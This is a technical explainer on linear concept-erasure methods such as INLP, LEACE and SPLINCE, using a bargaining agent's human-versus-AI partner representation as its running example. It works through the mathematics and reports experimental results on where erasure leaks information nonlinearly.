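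Removing x₁ alone would have been enough. The remaining coordinate, x₂, has the same distribution for both kinds of partner, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, could have beaten chance. INLP does not find this solution because it removes the direction that best predicts partner type, which is not the best direction to erase. *LEACE* proves that linear probes can do no better than guessing if and only if the class means are equal, and its closed-form edit removes only one dimension on these data.

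One round of INLP makes the class means equal only if the probe's weights point along the difference between them. With classes like these, that requires the difference to be an eigenvector of Σ (a direction that Σ stretches without turning). This would hold if the noise were uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction. In a real model's activations, the difference would be an eigenvector only by coincidence, so one round is rarely enough.

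### The original results on gender

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. They labelled 7,500 words each as male-biased, female-biased and neutral. A linear classifier separated the male and female words with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0% after the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, because INLP guarantees protection only against linear classifiers.

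Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand. A linear classifier was 54.4% accurate after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after removing ten hand-chosen directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she". But words with similar gender biases still tended to be near each other. The correlation between a profession's original gender bias and the share of its nearest neighbours with a male or female bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

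The second test used a classifier to predict people's professions from 393,423 short biographies. With BERT's vectors and 300 probes, the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier was right fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. When the classifier used word counts instead, the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose slightly.

Erasure lowers accuracy more when the erased attribute is correlated with the task. In an experiment on the sentiment of tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues varied how often each sentiment came from writers of African American English. With no correlation, erasing the writer's group lowered accuracy by one point. When 80% of the positive tweets came from that group, erasure cut the gap between groups from 0.45 to 0.15 but lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. If the AI partners in an agent's fitting data reject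 most low offers and the humans accept them, erasing partner type will probably make the agent worse at anticipating a rejection.

For these classification tests, each probe learned from examples with only one task label, such as biographies of nurses. This helps the probe find differences that averages over the whole dataset hide. A developer could do the same by training each iteration's probe on one bargaining situation, such as the turn after a rejected offer.

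### Limiting the number of directions

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proposed an alternative called R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure). It treats erasure as a minimax game:

min over θ, max over P: Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, θ·Pxᵢ)

R-LACE trains a predictor with weights θ to predict the label y from the edited activation, while choosing a projection P that maximizes the predictor's loss and removes at most k directions. The developer sets k, ideally to the smallest number that works. For ordinary classification, this game between predictor and projection has no known formula for its solution. R-LACE therefore enlarges the set of allowed projections to a convex set, which is easier to search, and alternates between improving the predictor and improving the projection.

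For linear regression, the best single direction to remove is the covariance between the activations and the label, which is (1, 0) in the two-dimensional example. INLP instead first removes the direction of the best regressor's weights, which again point along (2, −1).

The difference is large in practice. The table gives results for predicting professions from BERT vectors that the researchers had compressed to 300 dimensions. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

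| Edit | Gender probe accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |

INLP had to remove a third of the dimensions to get about the same result as R-LACE, which removed only one. INLP reduced the gap slightly more, so removing the additional directions helped a little.

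An even simpler method is to remove the difference between the class means in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that this hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the nearest neighbours of fewer words. INLP did better on a test of gendered word associations. According to the paper, this probably doesn't mean that INLP removed subtler bias, partly because most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender.

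### Amnesic probing

Researchers can also use INLP to test whether a model relies on a property. They erase the property, let the model continue from the edited activations, and see whether its output changes. Elazar and colleagues call this amnesic probing.

Any large edit can change a model's output, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They edited BERT's final layer and measured how often the model could still predict a word that was visible in its input. INLP removed 264 directions to erase coarse part-of-speech information, which cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from the specific directions INLP removed.

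Other properties were easy to decode, but the model apparently didn't use them. A probe was 85.1% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for guessing, yet erasing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly higher than before. If partner type behaved like this in a bargaining agent, erasing it at that layer would have little purpose.

Comparing INLP with random removal is uninformative when INLP removes almost every dimension. To erase grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing a similar number of random dimensions also lowered it to 12.3%.

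Another control gives the model the erased label back as an extra input and retrains the layer that follows. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed other information as well. As the paper acknowledges, even a full recovery doesn't prove that INLP removed nothing else, because the label may be enough to compensate for the loss.

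### When the probe uses the wrong features

Removing random directions shows how much harm an arbitrary edit does, but not whether the directions INLP learned contain only partner type. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that directions learned this way often contain other information too.

The proof assumes conditions that should favour the probe. The concept and the model's task have separate features, and the concept's own features predict its label perfectly. The probe is a max-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the closest examples. If the task features help to separate those examples, the probe also gives those features some weight, because this widens the margin even though accuracy can't improve. INLP then removes a direction that mixes concept and task features.

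In the two-dimensional data, removing a slanted direction can create the unequal treatment it was meant to prevent. Suppose an agent ignores partner type and demands 7 whenever the second entry, x₂, is above 1. It demands 7 from 24% of humans and 24% of AIs. After one round of INLP, the second entry becomes 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂, which depends on partner type, and the agent demands 7 from 17% of humans and 34% of AIs. After the second round, the entry is always 0 and the agent never demands 7. In an amnesic test, either change would count as evidence that the agent had relied on partner type.

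Retraining the decision rule on the edited activations could repair some of this, and Ravfogel and colleagues did retrain their classifier's last layer. But an owner who edits a language model's activations as it runs usually leaves the later layers unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained classifiers. They trained classifiers only on examples where a concept took a single value, so the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then applied INLP. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced this classifier to guessing whenever concept and task were correlated. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task where concept and task labels agreed 80% of the time, they stopped when accuracy began to fall. Changing the concept in the text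 then moved the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

INLP could easily remove politeness and question-asking by mistake, since Metzgar found that both vary with partner labels in Llama-2. If a probe relies on questions, INLP will remove the direction that tracks them, and the agent might forget which ones its partner hasn't answered. The first round may be more likely to affect questions, because Metzgar's probe direction affected them but not politeness. Later rounds could remove politeness, because each new probe uses whatever still predicts the label. The agent may then fail to recognize "3 is a little low for me, I'm afraid" as a refusal.

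Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in four more recent models. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, they steered the models with directions derived from instructions to take or avoid risks in a game. After they removed surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, the directions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour. These directions came mostly from differences between average activations rather than from INLP, and none concerned partners. But demands are also quantities, so a direction fitted to an agent's demands of 5 from humans and 7 from AIs could mostly encode "name a bigger number".

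Better data can prevent some of this. Kumar and colleagues recommend counterfactual examples, which change the concept and keep the rest of the text the same. For label cues, these can be pairs that differ only in the stated label. Counterfactual examples are harder to make for text cues, because changing who wrote a message also changes its style.

It also helps to measure what else an eraser removes. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, define the interference of one concept with another as

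1 − (score after erasure) / (score before erasure)

where the score is how much a probe for the other concept improves on a constant guess. A value of 0 means that the other concept is as readable as before, and 1 means that it is gone. In the two-dimensional example, with linear regression as the probe for the last offer, removing x₁ gives an interference of 0.25. One round of INLP gives 0.57, and the second takes it to 1. A developer could run the same check for politeness, questions and offers before putting an eraser into a bargaining agent.

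## LEACE: erasure in closed form

INLP trains one probe after another until none of them works. LEACE calculates the edit without probes, using three quantities that a developer can measure on labelled conversations: the average activation for human partners, the average for AI partners, and the covariance of all the activations. The mathematics holds for any two classes, but the experiments concern concepts other than the human-or-AI distinction, such as gender, speaker identity and sycophancy.

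### What linear guardedness means

A linear probe gives an activation x the score b + w·x, and a loss function penalises the score according to the true label. *LEACE* calls a concept linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant score. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses. Log loss, which most probes use in training, and squared error are both convex.

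Let z be 1 for an AI partner and 0 for a human, let p be the share of AI partners, and let μ be the average of all activations. Linear guardedness is equivalent to two conditions that are much easier to check: the average activations for human and AI partners are equal, and the covariance between the activations and z is zero.

These two conditions are the same because

Cov(x, z) = E[zx] − pμ = p(μ_AI − μ) = p(1 − p)(μ_AI − μ_human)

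As long as both kinds of partner occur, p(1 − p) is positive, so the covariance is zero exactly when the averages are equal.

Equal averages imply guardedness. Because the loss is convex, any linear probe's average loss on human partners is at least the loss it would have if every human partner received the average human score. That score is b + w·μ_human, because the probe is linear. The same is true for AI partners, with μ_AI in place of μ_human. If both averages equal μ, both scores are b + w·μ, so the probe does no better than a constant prediction.

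Guardedness also implies equal averages. Consider a probe with zero weights that always outputs p, the best constant guess under log loss. The slope of its expected loss with respect to the weights is E[(p − z)x], which equals −Cov(x, z). If the covariance were not zero, moving the weights slightly in its direction would lower the loss, so the constant guess would not be the best linear probe. Belrose and colleagues prove the result for any number of classes.

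Accuracy is not a convex loss, so guardedness doesn't strictly limit it. Suppose one entry of the activation is −1 for 90% of human partners and 9 for the other 10%, while it is 1 for 90% of AI partners and −9 for the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so a probe trained with log loss gives this entry zero weight and can only guess. But the rule "AI if the entry is above 0" is right 90% of the time. A later layer of the model could apply a threshold like this one.

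### Deriving the edit

Many edits, such as replacing every activation with zeros, make the average activations for human and AI partners equal. LEACE uses the affine map r(x) = Px + b that does this with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(x) − x‖². The map changes the difference between the averages from d = μ_AI − μ_human to Pd, so P must satisfy Pd = 0.

The solution has three steps. Let Σ be the covariance of all the activations, human and AI together, and let W = Σ^(−1/2).

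1. Whiten the activations: y = W(x − μ). Every direction now has variance 1, and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.
2. Project out the difference between the averages, which is now Wd. With u = Wd / ‖Wd‖, this gives y′ = y − (u·y)u.
3. Unwhiten: x′ = μ + W⁻¹y′.

Whitening makes the edit as small as possible. After whitening, the two averages differ only along u, so everything perpendicular to u is uncorrelated with partner type and the edit can leave it unchanged. The edit must remove the component along u. That component is uncorrelated with everything left unchanged, so no linear function of the rest predicts it better than its average, which is zero. Setting it to zero is therefore the smallest edit. *LEACE* shows that the same map is also the smallest edit if the developer weights some dimensions more heavily than others.

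The three steps combine into

r(x) = x − [d·Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / d·Σ⁻¹d] d

In the two-dimensional example from the INLP section, μ = (0, 0) and d = (2, 0). The gap between the classes adds 1 to the variance of x₁, so the covariance of all the activations is

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

This gives Σ⁻¹d = (4/3, −2/3) and d·Σ⁻¹d = 8/3. The term in square brackets is x₁/2 − x₂/4, and multiplying it by d gives (x₁ − x₂/2, 0). So LEACE sends

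(x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂)

Both averages move to (0, 0). The mean squared change is the variance of x₁ − x₂/2, which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Deleting x₁ would also make the averages equal, but the mean squared change would be 2, the whole variance of x₁. LEACE changes the data less because it replaces x₁ with the best linear guess at x₁ from x₂.

That guess matters when later layers still use x₁. Suppose an agent demands 7 whenever x₁ is above 1. Before the edit, it demands 7 from 2% of humans and 50% of AIs. After LEACE, it demands 7 from 8% of each. If the developer deleted x₁ instead, the agent would never demand 7. LEACE does not change x₂, so it does not affect the agent from the INLP section, which demands 7 whenever x₂ is above 1.

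Equal treatment is complete here only because x₂ has the same distribution for both kinds of partner. In general, LEACE equalises only the averages.

### Why one step is enough

The first INLP probe computes the score 2x₁ − x₂. LEACE and one round of INLP both move every activation onto the line where this score is zero, which runs through (0, 0) and (1, 2), but in different directions.

INLP moves each activation to the line at right angles, which leaves the two averages apart. LEACE moves each activation horizontally to the line, parallel to the difference between the averages, so the two averages land on the same point.

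| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Averages equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (k, 2k), where k = (x₁ + 2x₂)/5 | 1.2 | No |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | Yes |
| Deleting x₁ | (0, x₂) | 2 | Yes |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | Yes |

LEACE is one round of INLP in whitened coordinates. After whitening, the best probe's weights point along the difference between the class averages, so removing the probe's direction also removes that difference. The number of rounds INLP needs therefore depends on the coordinates as well as the concept. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) makes this point in general and states that, for a two-class concept, the subspace to remove is the single direction between the averages. If INLP takes 35 rounds to hide partner type, that is not evidence that the model represents partner type in 35 dimensions.

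Belrose and colleagues compared three methods for erasing gender from BERT's representations. Only LEACE reduced probe accuracy to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took about a hundred times as long, and INLP fell well short.

A slanted projection like this can make an activation longer, as when (0, 2) becomes (1, 2) in the example. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, activations in some models grew until the output was no longer a valid number. They fixed this by mixing in some of the ordinary right-angled projection whenever the edit would increase the total variance. The mixture still makes the averages equal, because both projections do.

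### Three partner types

An agent may need to distinguish a human, a different model and a copy of itself. Let p_H, p_M and p_C be the shares of the three types. Their averages always satisfy

p_H(μ_H − μ) + p_M(μ_M − μ) + p_C(μ_C − μ) = 0

so any two of the differences determine the third. All three lie in one plane, and LEACE has to remove at most two directions (or one, if the averages happen to lie on a line). In general, k classes need at most k − 1. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and probes still beat the best constant guess.

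Removing both directions also hides whether the partner is a copy, the one fact about partner type that the agent has a good reason to use. A developer who wants to keep that information could fit a two-class eraser on only humans and other models. This makes the averages for those two classes equal, and copies remain distinguishable unless their average differs from the others only along the removed direction.

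Fitting on "human" against "any AI" would instead make the human average equal to the average over all AI partners. If a tenth of those partners were copies, the human average would end up a tenth of the way from the average for other models to the average for copies, so a linear probe might still separate humans from other models slightly.

### Ablation and steering

Difference-of-means ablation, the one-step removal of the difference between the class means, is a common way to remove a behaviour from a language model. If s is that difference scaled to length 1, the edit is

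x′ = x − (s·x)s

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this ablation is exactly LEACE when the activations have mean zero and are whitened. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so although ablation still makes the averages equal and protects against linear probes just as well, it makes a larger edit than necessary. In the example, it deletes x₁. It also sets the component along s to zero rather than to its average. If x₁ averaged 10 instead of 0, the mean squared change would be 102 with ablation and still 1.5 with LEACE.

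Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it doesn't erase the distinction between human and AI partners. Metzgar used it to shift Llama-2's activations towards "human" or "AI". If an owner shifted an agent's activations towards "human" for every partner, the average activations for human and AI partners would move by the same amount. The gap between them would stay the same, and a newly trained probe would be as accurate as before.

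Subtracting twice as much as LEACE subtracts swaps the two classes. Gaintseva and colleagues call this LEACE-Switch and show that it is the smallest affine edit that reverses the covariance between activation and label. In the example, (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₂ − x₁, x₂), which exchanges the human and AI averages. This edit could make a good test of a bargaining agent, though the agent's owner would not want the edit in regular use. If the agent's demands of humans and AIs also change places, the agent probably uses the direction that LEACE removes.

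LEACE-Switch assumes that every example belongs to one of the two classes and that the swap should go both ways. MidSteer, the paper's main method, drops both assumptions. It could turn "AI" into "human" without doing the reverse, even in data where some prompts involve no partner. All of these edits are affine, so a developer can often merge them into the model's weights, and the edited model then runs as fast as the original.

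### Using the true label

LEACE uses labels only for fitting. After that, it edits each activation without being told what the partner is. If the developer does know the partner's type every time the agent runs, a smaller edit is possible. *LEACE* calls it oracle LEACE:

x′ = x − Cov(x, z)(z − p) / Var(z)

For two classes, oracle LEACE subtracts the average for the partner's type and adds back the overall average. In the example, x₁ is the partner's type t plus the conversation length c, so oracle LEACE subtracts t and leaves c unchanged. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 1.5 for ordinary LEACE.

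Ordinary LEACE is the oracle version with the true label replaced by a linear regression's prediction of it, scaled up to compensate for the prediction's error. The mean squared change it makes to the representations is the oracle's divided by R², the share of the label's variance that the regression explains. Here R² is 2/3, so the change is 1.5 times the oracle's.

Oracle LEACE needs accurate labels. If an AI partner claims to be human and the system labels it as human, the edit subtracts the human average and moves the partner's expected activation from (1, 0) to (2, 0), further from the human average than before. Ordinary LEACE is therefore safer where partners describe themselves, though the oracle version may well be the better choice on a platform that verifies who is bargaining.

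### Protecting what the agent needs

LEACE keeps the overall change small, but it takes no account of which information the agent needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement: the edit must leave the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label y unchanged. Their method, SPLINCE, makes the smallest edit that satisfies

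P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

Suppose the agent needs c, the length of the conversation. Before the edit, c has a covariance of 1 with both x₁ and x₂. LEACE reduces its covariance with x₁ to 0.5. SPLINCE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), which restores that covariance to 1. However, the mean squared change is then 2 instead of 1.5, and x₁, which didn't contain the partner's last offer before the edit, now contains it as strongly as x₂ does.

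SPLINCE does not recover lost information. After either edit, both entries depend only on x₂, and a linear regression can explain half the variance of c, down from two thirds. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if a developer retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation, LEACE and SPLINCE lead to identical predictions. The choice between them matters when the later layers stay unchanged, as they normally would in a bargaining agent.

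Experiments with Llama models show that the choice of erasure method can greatly affect how much a model still relies on the information meant to be kept. The researchers edited the last layer to remove stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a word's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7 before the edit. The factor was 12.1 after LEACE and 5.9 after SAL (spectral attribute removal), which works like LEACE without whitening. After SPLINCE it was 24.3, so the model relied on factual gender more than before the edit. In Llama 3 8B, the factor fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLINCE. All the methods removed the influence of stereotypes about equally well.

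Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in the middle of a model, so it may be a poor choice there. It also has no solution when the signal to be preserved lies exactly along the direction to be erased. If AI partners reject low offers, humans accept them, and nothing else in the activations predicts a rejection, then no linear edit can erase partner type and keep the prediction.

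### New conversations

The proof assumes the developer knows the true averages and covariance. In practice, the developer estimates them from a sample. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, guardedness then holds on that sample but is not guaranteed on new data.

For example, suppose activations vary equally in 100 directions and the human and AI averages are 2 standard deviations apart, so the best probe is 84% accurate. A developer estimates the averages from 60 human and 60 AI conversations and removes the direction of the difference between them. Because of random error in the estimates, this direction differs from the true one, and the best linear probe is still about 75% accurate on new conversations. Its accuracy falls to about 61% with 600 conversations of each kind and about 54% with 6,000.

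A probe trained on the data used to fit the eraser would find nothing, however much information remains in new conversations, because the edit makes the averages for human and AI partners exactly equal in that data.

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) avoided the problem by using separate data to fit the eraser, train the probe and test it. For gender in the original BERT, LEACE still removed nearly all the linear information. It did noticeably worse on a further-trained version of BERT, and in HuBERT, a speech model, it left a substantial amount. When the researchers used the same data for the eraser and the probe, the information about speakers in HuBERT seemed to disappear completely.

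Razdan and Balamurugan used the same three-way separation in their study of seven traits, with 120 examples for each eraser, 40 for the fresh probe and 40 for the final test. LEACE removed one direction and reduced the probes' average accuracy from 89.3% to 66.3%. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced accuracy by about the same amount but changed the activations seven times as much. One round reduced accuracy only to 82.9%.

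An accuracy of 66.3% is still far above the 50% that LEACE guarantees on its own fitting data. The small sample is probably a large part of the reason. The activations in this study had between 1,536 and 4,096 dimensions, and with 120 examples a linear regression can usually fit the labels perfectly. LEACE then behaves just like the oracle version on the fitting data, but the regression predicts the labels of new data much less accurately, which makes the edit much worse there too.

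### From label cues to text cues

More data does not help if the new conversations differ systematically from the old ones. But if only the share of AI partners changes, even from 10% to 90%, and each kind of partner behaves as before, the edited averages remain equal.

A change of cue is more serious. Suppose a developer fits LEACE on pairs of prompts that differ only in the words "a human" and "an AI", and the agent then interacts with unlabelled partners whose writing reveals which they are. LEACE removes the difference the label makes to the activations, but it removes the difference the writing makes only if that difference lies in the same direction.

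In the two-dimensional example, LEACE changes any difference (a, b) between averages to (b/2, b). The label's difference, (2, 0), becomes (0, 0). If human and AI writing differ by (2, 1), a difference of (0.5, 1) remains. If they differ by (0, 1), the result is also (0.5, 1), so the edit has introduced a difference in x₁ where there was none. An agent whose demands depend only on x₁ would then treat these unlabelled partners unequally, which it would not have done without the eraser. Deleting x₁ avoids this problem because it doesn't fill in x₁ from x₂.

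No published study seems to have fitted an eraser on prompts that label the partner and tested it on prompts where only writing style distinguishes a human from an AI. The closest evidence comes from Razdan and Balamurugan, who fitted erasers on some wordings of an instruction and tested them on others. On the new wordings, LEACE reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 65.1%, about the same as on new questions with familiar wordings. This is mildly encouraging, but every wording was an explicit instruction, so the change was more like replacing "an AI" with "a language model" than removing the label.

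Results on voices are less encouraging. Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE on 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others, and a good deal of speaker information remained. Fitting on 1,172 speakers helped only a little. Removing several hundred directions helped more, but those directions also contained more information about the sounds of speech. An eraser fitted on a few AI systems could similarly fail on a new one. The problem may be milder for partner type, because the eraser only has to remove what distinguishes AI systems in general from people, not what distinguishes the systems from each other.

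A developer who expects both kinds of cue can erase both at once. The fitting data would need all four combinations of true author (human or AI) and stated label ("human" or "AI"). LEACE can then treat author and label as two separate concepts and remove the representation's covariance with each, which takes at most two directions.

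## How nonlinear computation recovers an erased distinction

After LEACE, the average activation is the same for human and AI partners, so a linear probe trained with a convex loss can't tell them apart. But much of the model's later computation is nonlinear, and nonlinear functions can respond to differences that remain when the averages are equal. Small mathematical examples show this for a single edited activation, without considering whether later layers can recover partner type from other tokens. The experiments cover other subjects, such as gender and images, rather than partner type.

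### Same average, different partners

Suppose x, one entry of the activation, is 0 for every human partner. For AI partners it is −1 half the time and +1 half the time. This could happen if x measured formality, humans wrote in an ordinary register, and AI partners were either very chatty or very formal.

Both averages are 0, so x has no covariance with partner type and LEACE leaves it unchanged. INLP leaves it unchanged too, because its first probe gives x no weight.

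Many MLPs use a nonlinear function called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of them compute an absolute value:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

This is 0 for humans and 1 for AIs. Once the MLP adds it to the residual stream, a linear probe one layer later can identify every partner correctly. Even one unit would break guardedness, because ReLU(x) averages 0 for humans and 0.5 for AIs. LEACE has not malfunctioned, because the entry x held no linear information to erase. The MLP created some from the nonlinear information in x.

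### A linear output layer can leak too

Now suppose no MLP follows the edit and the agent chooses its demand directly from x. A language model's output layer gives each option a score, or logit, which is a linear function of the activation. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and scales the results to add up to 1. Let the logits for demanding 3, 5 and 7 be −5x, 2 and 5x.

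| Partner | x | Logits for 3, 5, 7 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 5 | Chance of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| AI | −1 | 5, 2, −5 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| AI | +1 | −5, 2, 5 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

The average logits are 0, 2 and 0 for both types of partner, since LEACE guarantees equal averages for any linear score. But if the agent always takes the most likely option, it asks every human for 5 and never asks an AI for 5.

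The agent's average demand is 5 for both types of partner, so an owner who compared only averages would miss the problem. But a human who always demands 5 gets 5 every time, while an AI that does the same gets 5 when the agent asks for 3 and nothing when the agent asks for 7, for an average of 2.5.

The leak comes from choosing the largest logit. The boundary between any two options is linear, but a choice among three combines several boundaries. The agent here demands 5 when x lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and no single linear threshold can isolate that interval.

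A choice between two options can also depend on whether the partner is human or AI, even when the two groups have equal averages. If the agent could demand only 5 or 7, with logits of 2 and 5x respectively, it would demand 7 whenever x was above 0.4, which is true for half of the AIs and none of the humans.

### What the theorems on log-linear models prove

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that a linear output layer can leak an erased concept unless it chooses between only two options and certain conditions hold. The papers that introduced INLP and amnesic probing had assumed that it could not.

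A log-linear model computes linear scores and applies a softmax. Activations are log-linearly guarded, up to some small ε, if the best log-linear probe for partner type reduces log loss by less than ε compared with a constant guess.

The theorem for two options covers probes that output one of two probabilities, δ or 1 − δ, depending on which side of a linear boundary the activation falls. If no such probe gains as much as ε from the activation, then none can gain as much as ε from a two-way choice that a linear output layer makes from that activation. The choice is a linear threshold of the activation, and a probe that reads only the choice can only repeat it, reverse it or ignore it. Such a probe is therefore equivalent to one that reads the activation directly, which by assumption gains less than ε.

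LEACE does not guarantee this premise. In the example, the rule "AI if x is above 0.5" correctly classifies every human and half of the AIs, so it is 75% accurate when the two types are equally common. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the agent that chooses between 5 and 7.

The paper also shows that if humans and AIs are equally common and no linear classifier beats 50% accuracy by ε or more, the probability of each option in a two-way linear choice can differ between them by at most 2ε. If ε is one percentage point, the share of AIs from which the agent demands 7 can exceed the share of humans by at most two percentage points. The limit is tight, because in the example the best linear classifier is 25 points above chance and the agent's demand rates differ by 50 points.

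A fresh probe trained with log loss can't confirm that this condition holds, because it can miss an accurate threshold, as it would here. Finding the most accurate linear classifier is much harder than training such a probe.

If the two partner types are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance, the same share of human-partner and AI-partner activations falls above every linear threshold. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the two distributions are then identical, so the activations are independent of partner type and no computation, linear or nonlinear, can separate the two types.

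When a model chooses among more than two options, log-linear guarding doesn't guarantee that its choices hide partner type. If several linear boundaries divide the activation space into regions that each contain only one type of partner, then some multiclass log-linear model makes choices that reveal partner type almost perfectly, even when the activations are guarded. Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. If humans occupy two opposite quadrants and AIs the other two, both groups can have the same average activation, but a four-way choice that identifies the quadrant also identifies the partner. The theorem shows that an output layer that reveals partner type exists, but not that training a layer to choose demands would produce one.

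Their experiments showed the same difference. They used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies, until gender probes were at most 2 points better than always guessing the more common gender. Then they trained softmax classifiers solely to leak gender through their choice of label. With four to eight labels, the choices revealed gender perfectly. With two labels, these classifiers revealed less than the unedited representations did, and classifiers trained to predict one of two professions revealed much less still. A bargaining agent learned to predict text and follow instructions, so it is probably more like the profession classifiers, though it has more than two options.

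### When the difference reverses between situations

An agent often has other information that makes the leftover information useful, such as what kind of game it is playing. Suppose x is +1 for AIs and −1 for humans in one-round games, and the signs are reversed in repeated games. If both kinds of game are equally common with each type of partner, x averages 0 for both types, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. But within each kind of game, x still identifies the type of partner perfectly.

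Across all games, x is −1 half the time and +1 half the time for both partner types. It is therefore independent of partner type, so even a perfect nonlinear eraser applied to x alone would have nothing to remove. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives an equivalent example with binary digits and calls the general problem conditional leakage.

The agent needs information about which game it is playing, so the activation probably encodes the type of game too. Let g be +1 in one-round games and −1 in repeated ones. Then |g + x| is 2 for every AI partner and 0 for every human partner, and two ReLU units can compute it.

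Directions in language models sometimes reverse. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a simulated conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. If a direction for partner type reversed in this way, an eraser fitted to whole conversations could miss both the early and late differences, because they would cancel out in the average.

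A complete reversal isn't necessary. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that some conditional leakage is unavoidable whenever partner type is associated with something that the agent still predicts linearly. Suppose 80% of AI partners reject low offers, compared with 30% of humans, and a linear score predicts rejection. LEACE forces the average score to be the same for both types, even though AIs really do reject more often. If the score separates partners who reject from partners who accept by an amount s within each type, the two averages can match only if AIs score lower than humans who respond in the same way, by

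(0.8 − 0.3)s = 0.5s

An AI that is about to reject therefore scores halfway between a human who will accept and a human who will reject. In this case, the eraser would cause an agent that relied on this score to press AI partners harder than humans who would respond the same way.

### Chest X-rays and faces

The same paper measures the problem on a realistic task. A hospital wants to share the vectors that a vision model computes from chest X-rays, so that others can detect collapsed lungs, without revealing whether a patient had a chest tube, which is a sign of past treatment. Of the 19,237 images, 88% of those with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

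The researchers fitted LEACE on one group of patients, trained attackers to detect the tube on a second, and tested them on a third. Some attackers also received the diagnosis. The table gives AUC scores for the main vision model. Unless a tube row specifies a linear attacker, its score is for an attacker chosen from two candidates, one linear and one nonlinear.

| What the test predicts | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
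|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with a linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attacker still scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, even though two common checks passed. In the first, a linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5. In the second, the attack on the vector alone scored 0.804, below the 0.886 that anyone could get by guessing the tube from the diagnosis, so the vectors seemed to add nothing to the diagnosis.

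Some of this is sampling error. When the researchers refitted LEACE on the same vectors being attacked, so that its guarantee held exactly, a linear attacker that knew the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. The remaining signal is real but small. Most of what the strongest attacker found was either nonlinear or came from fitting the eraser on other patients.

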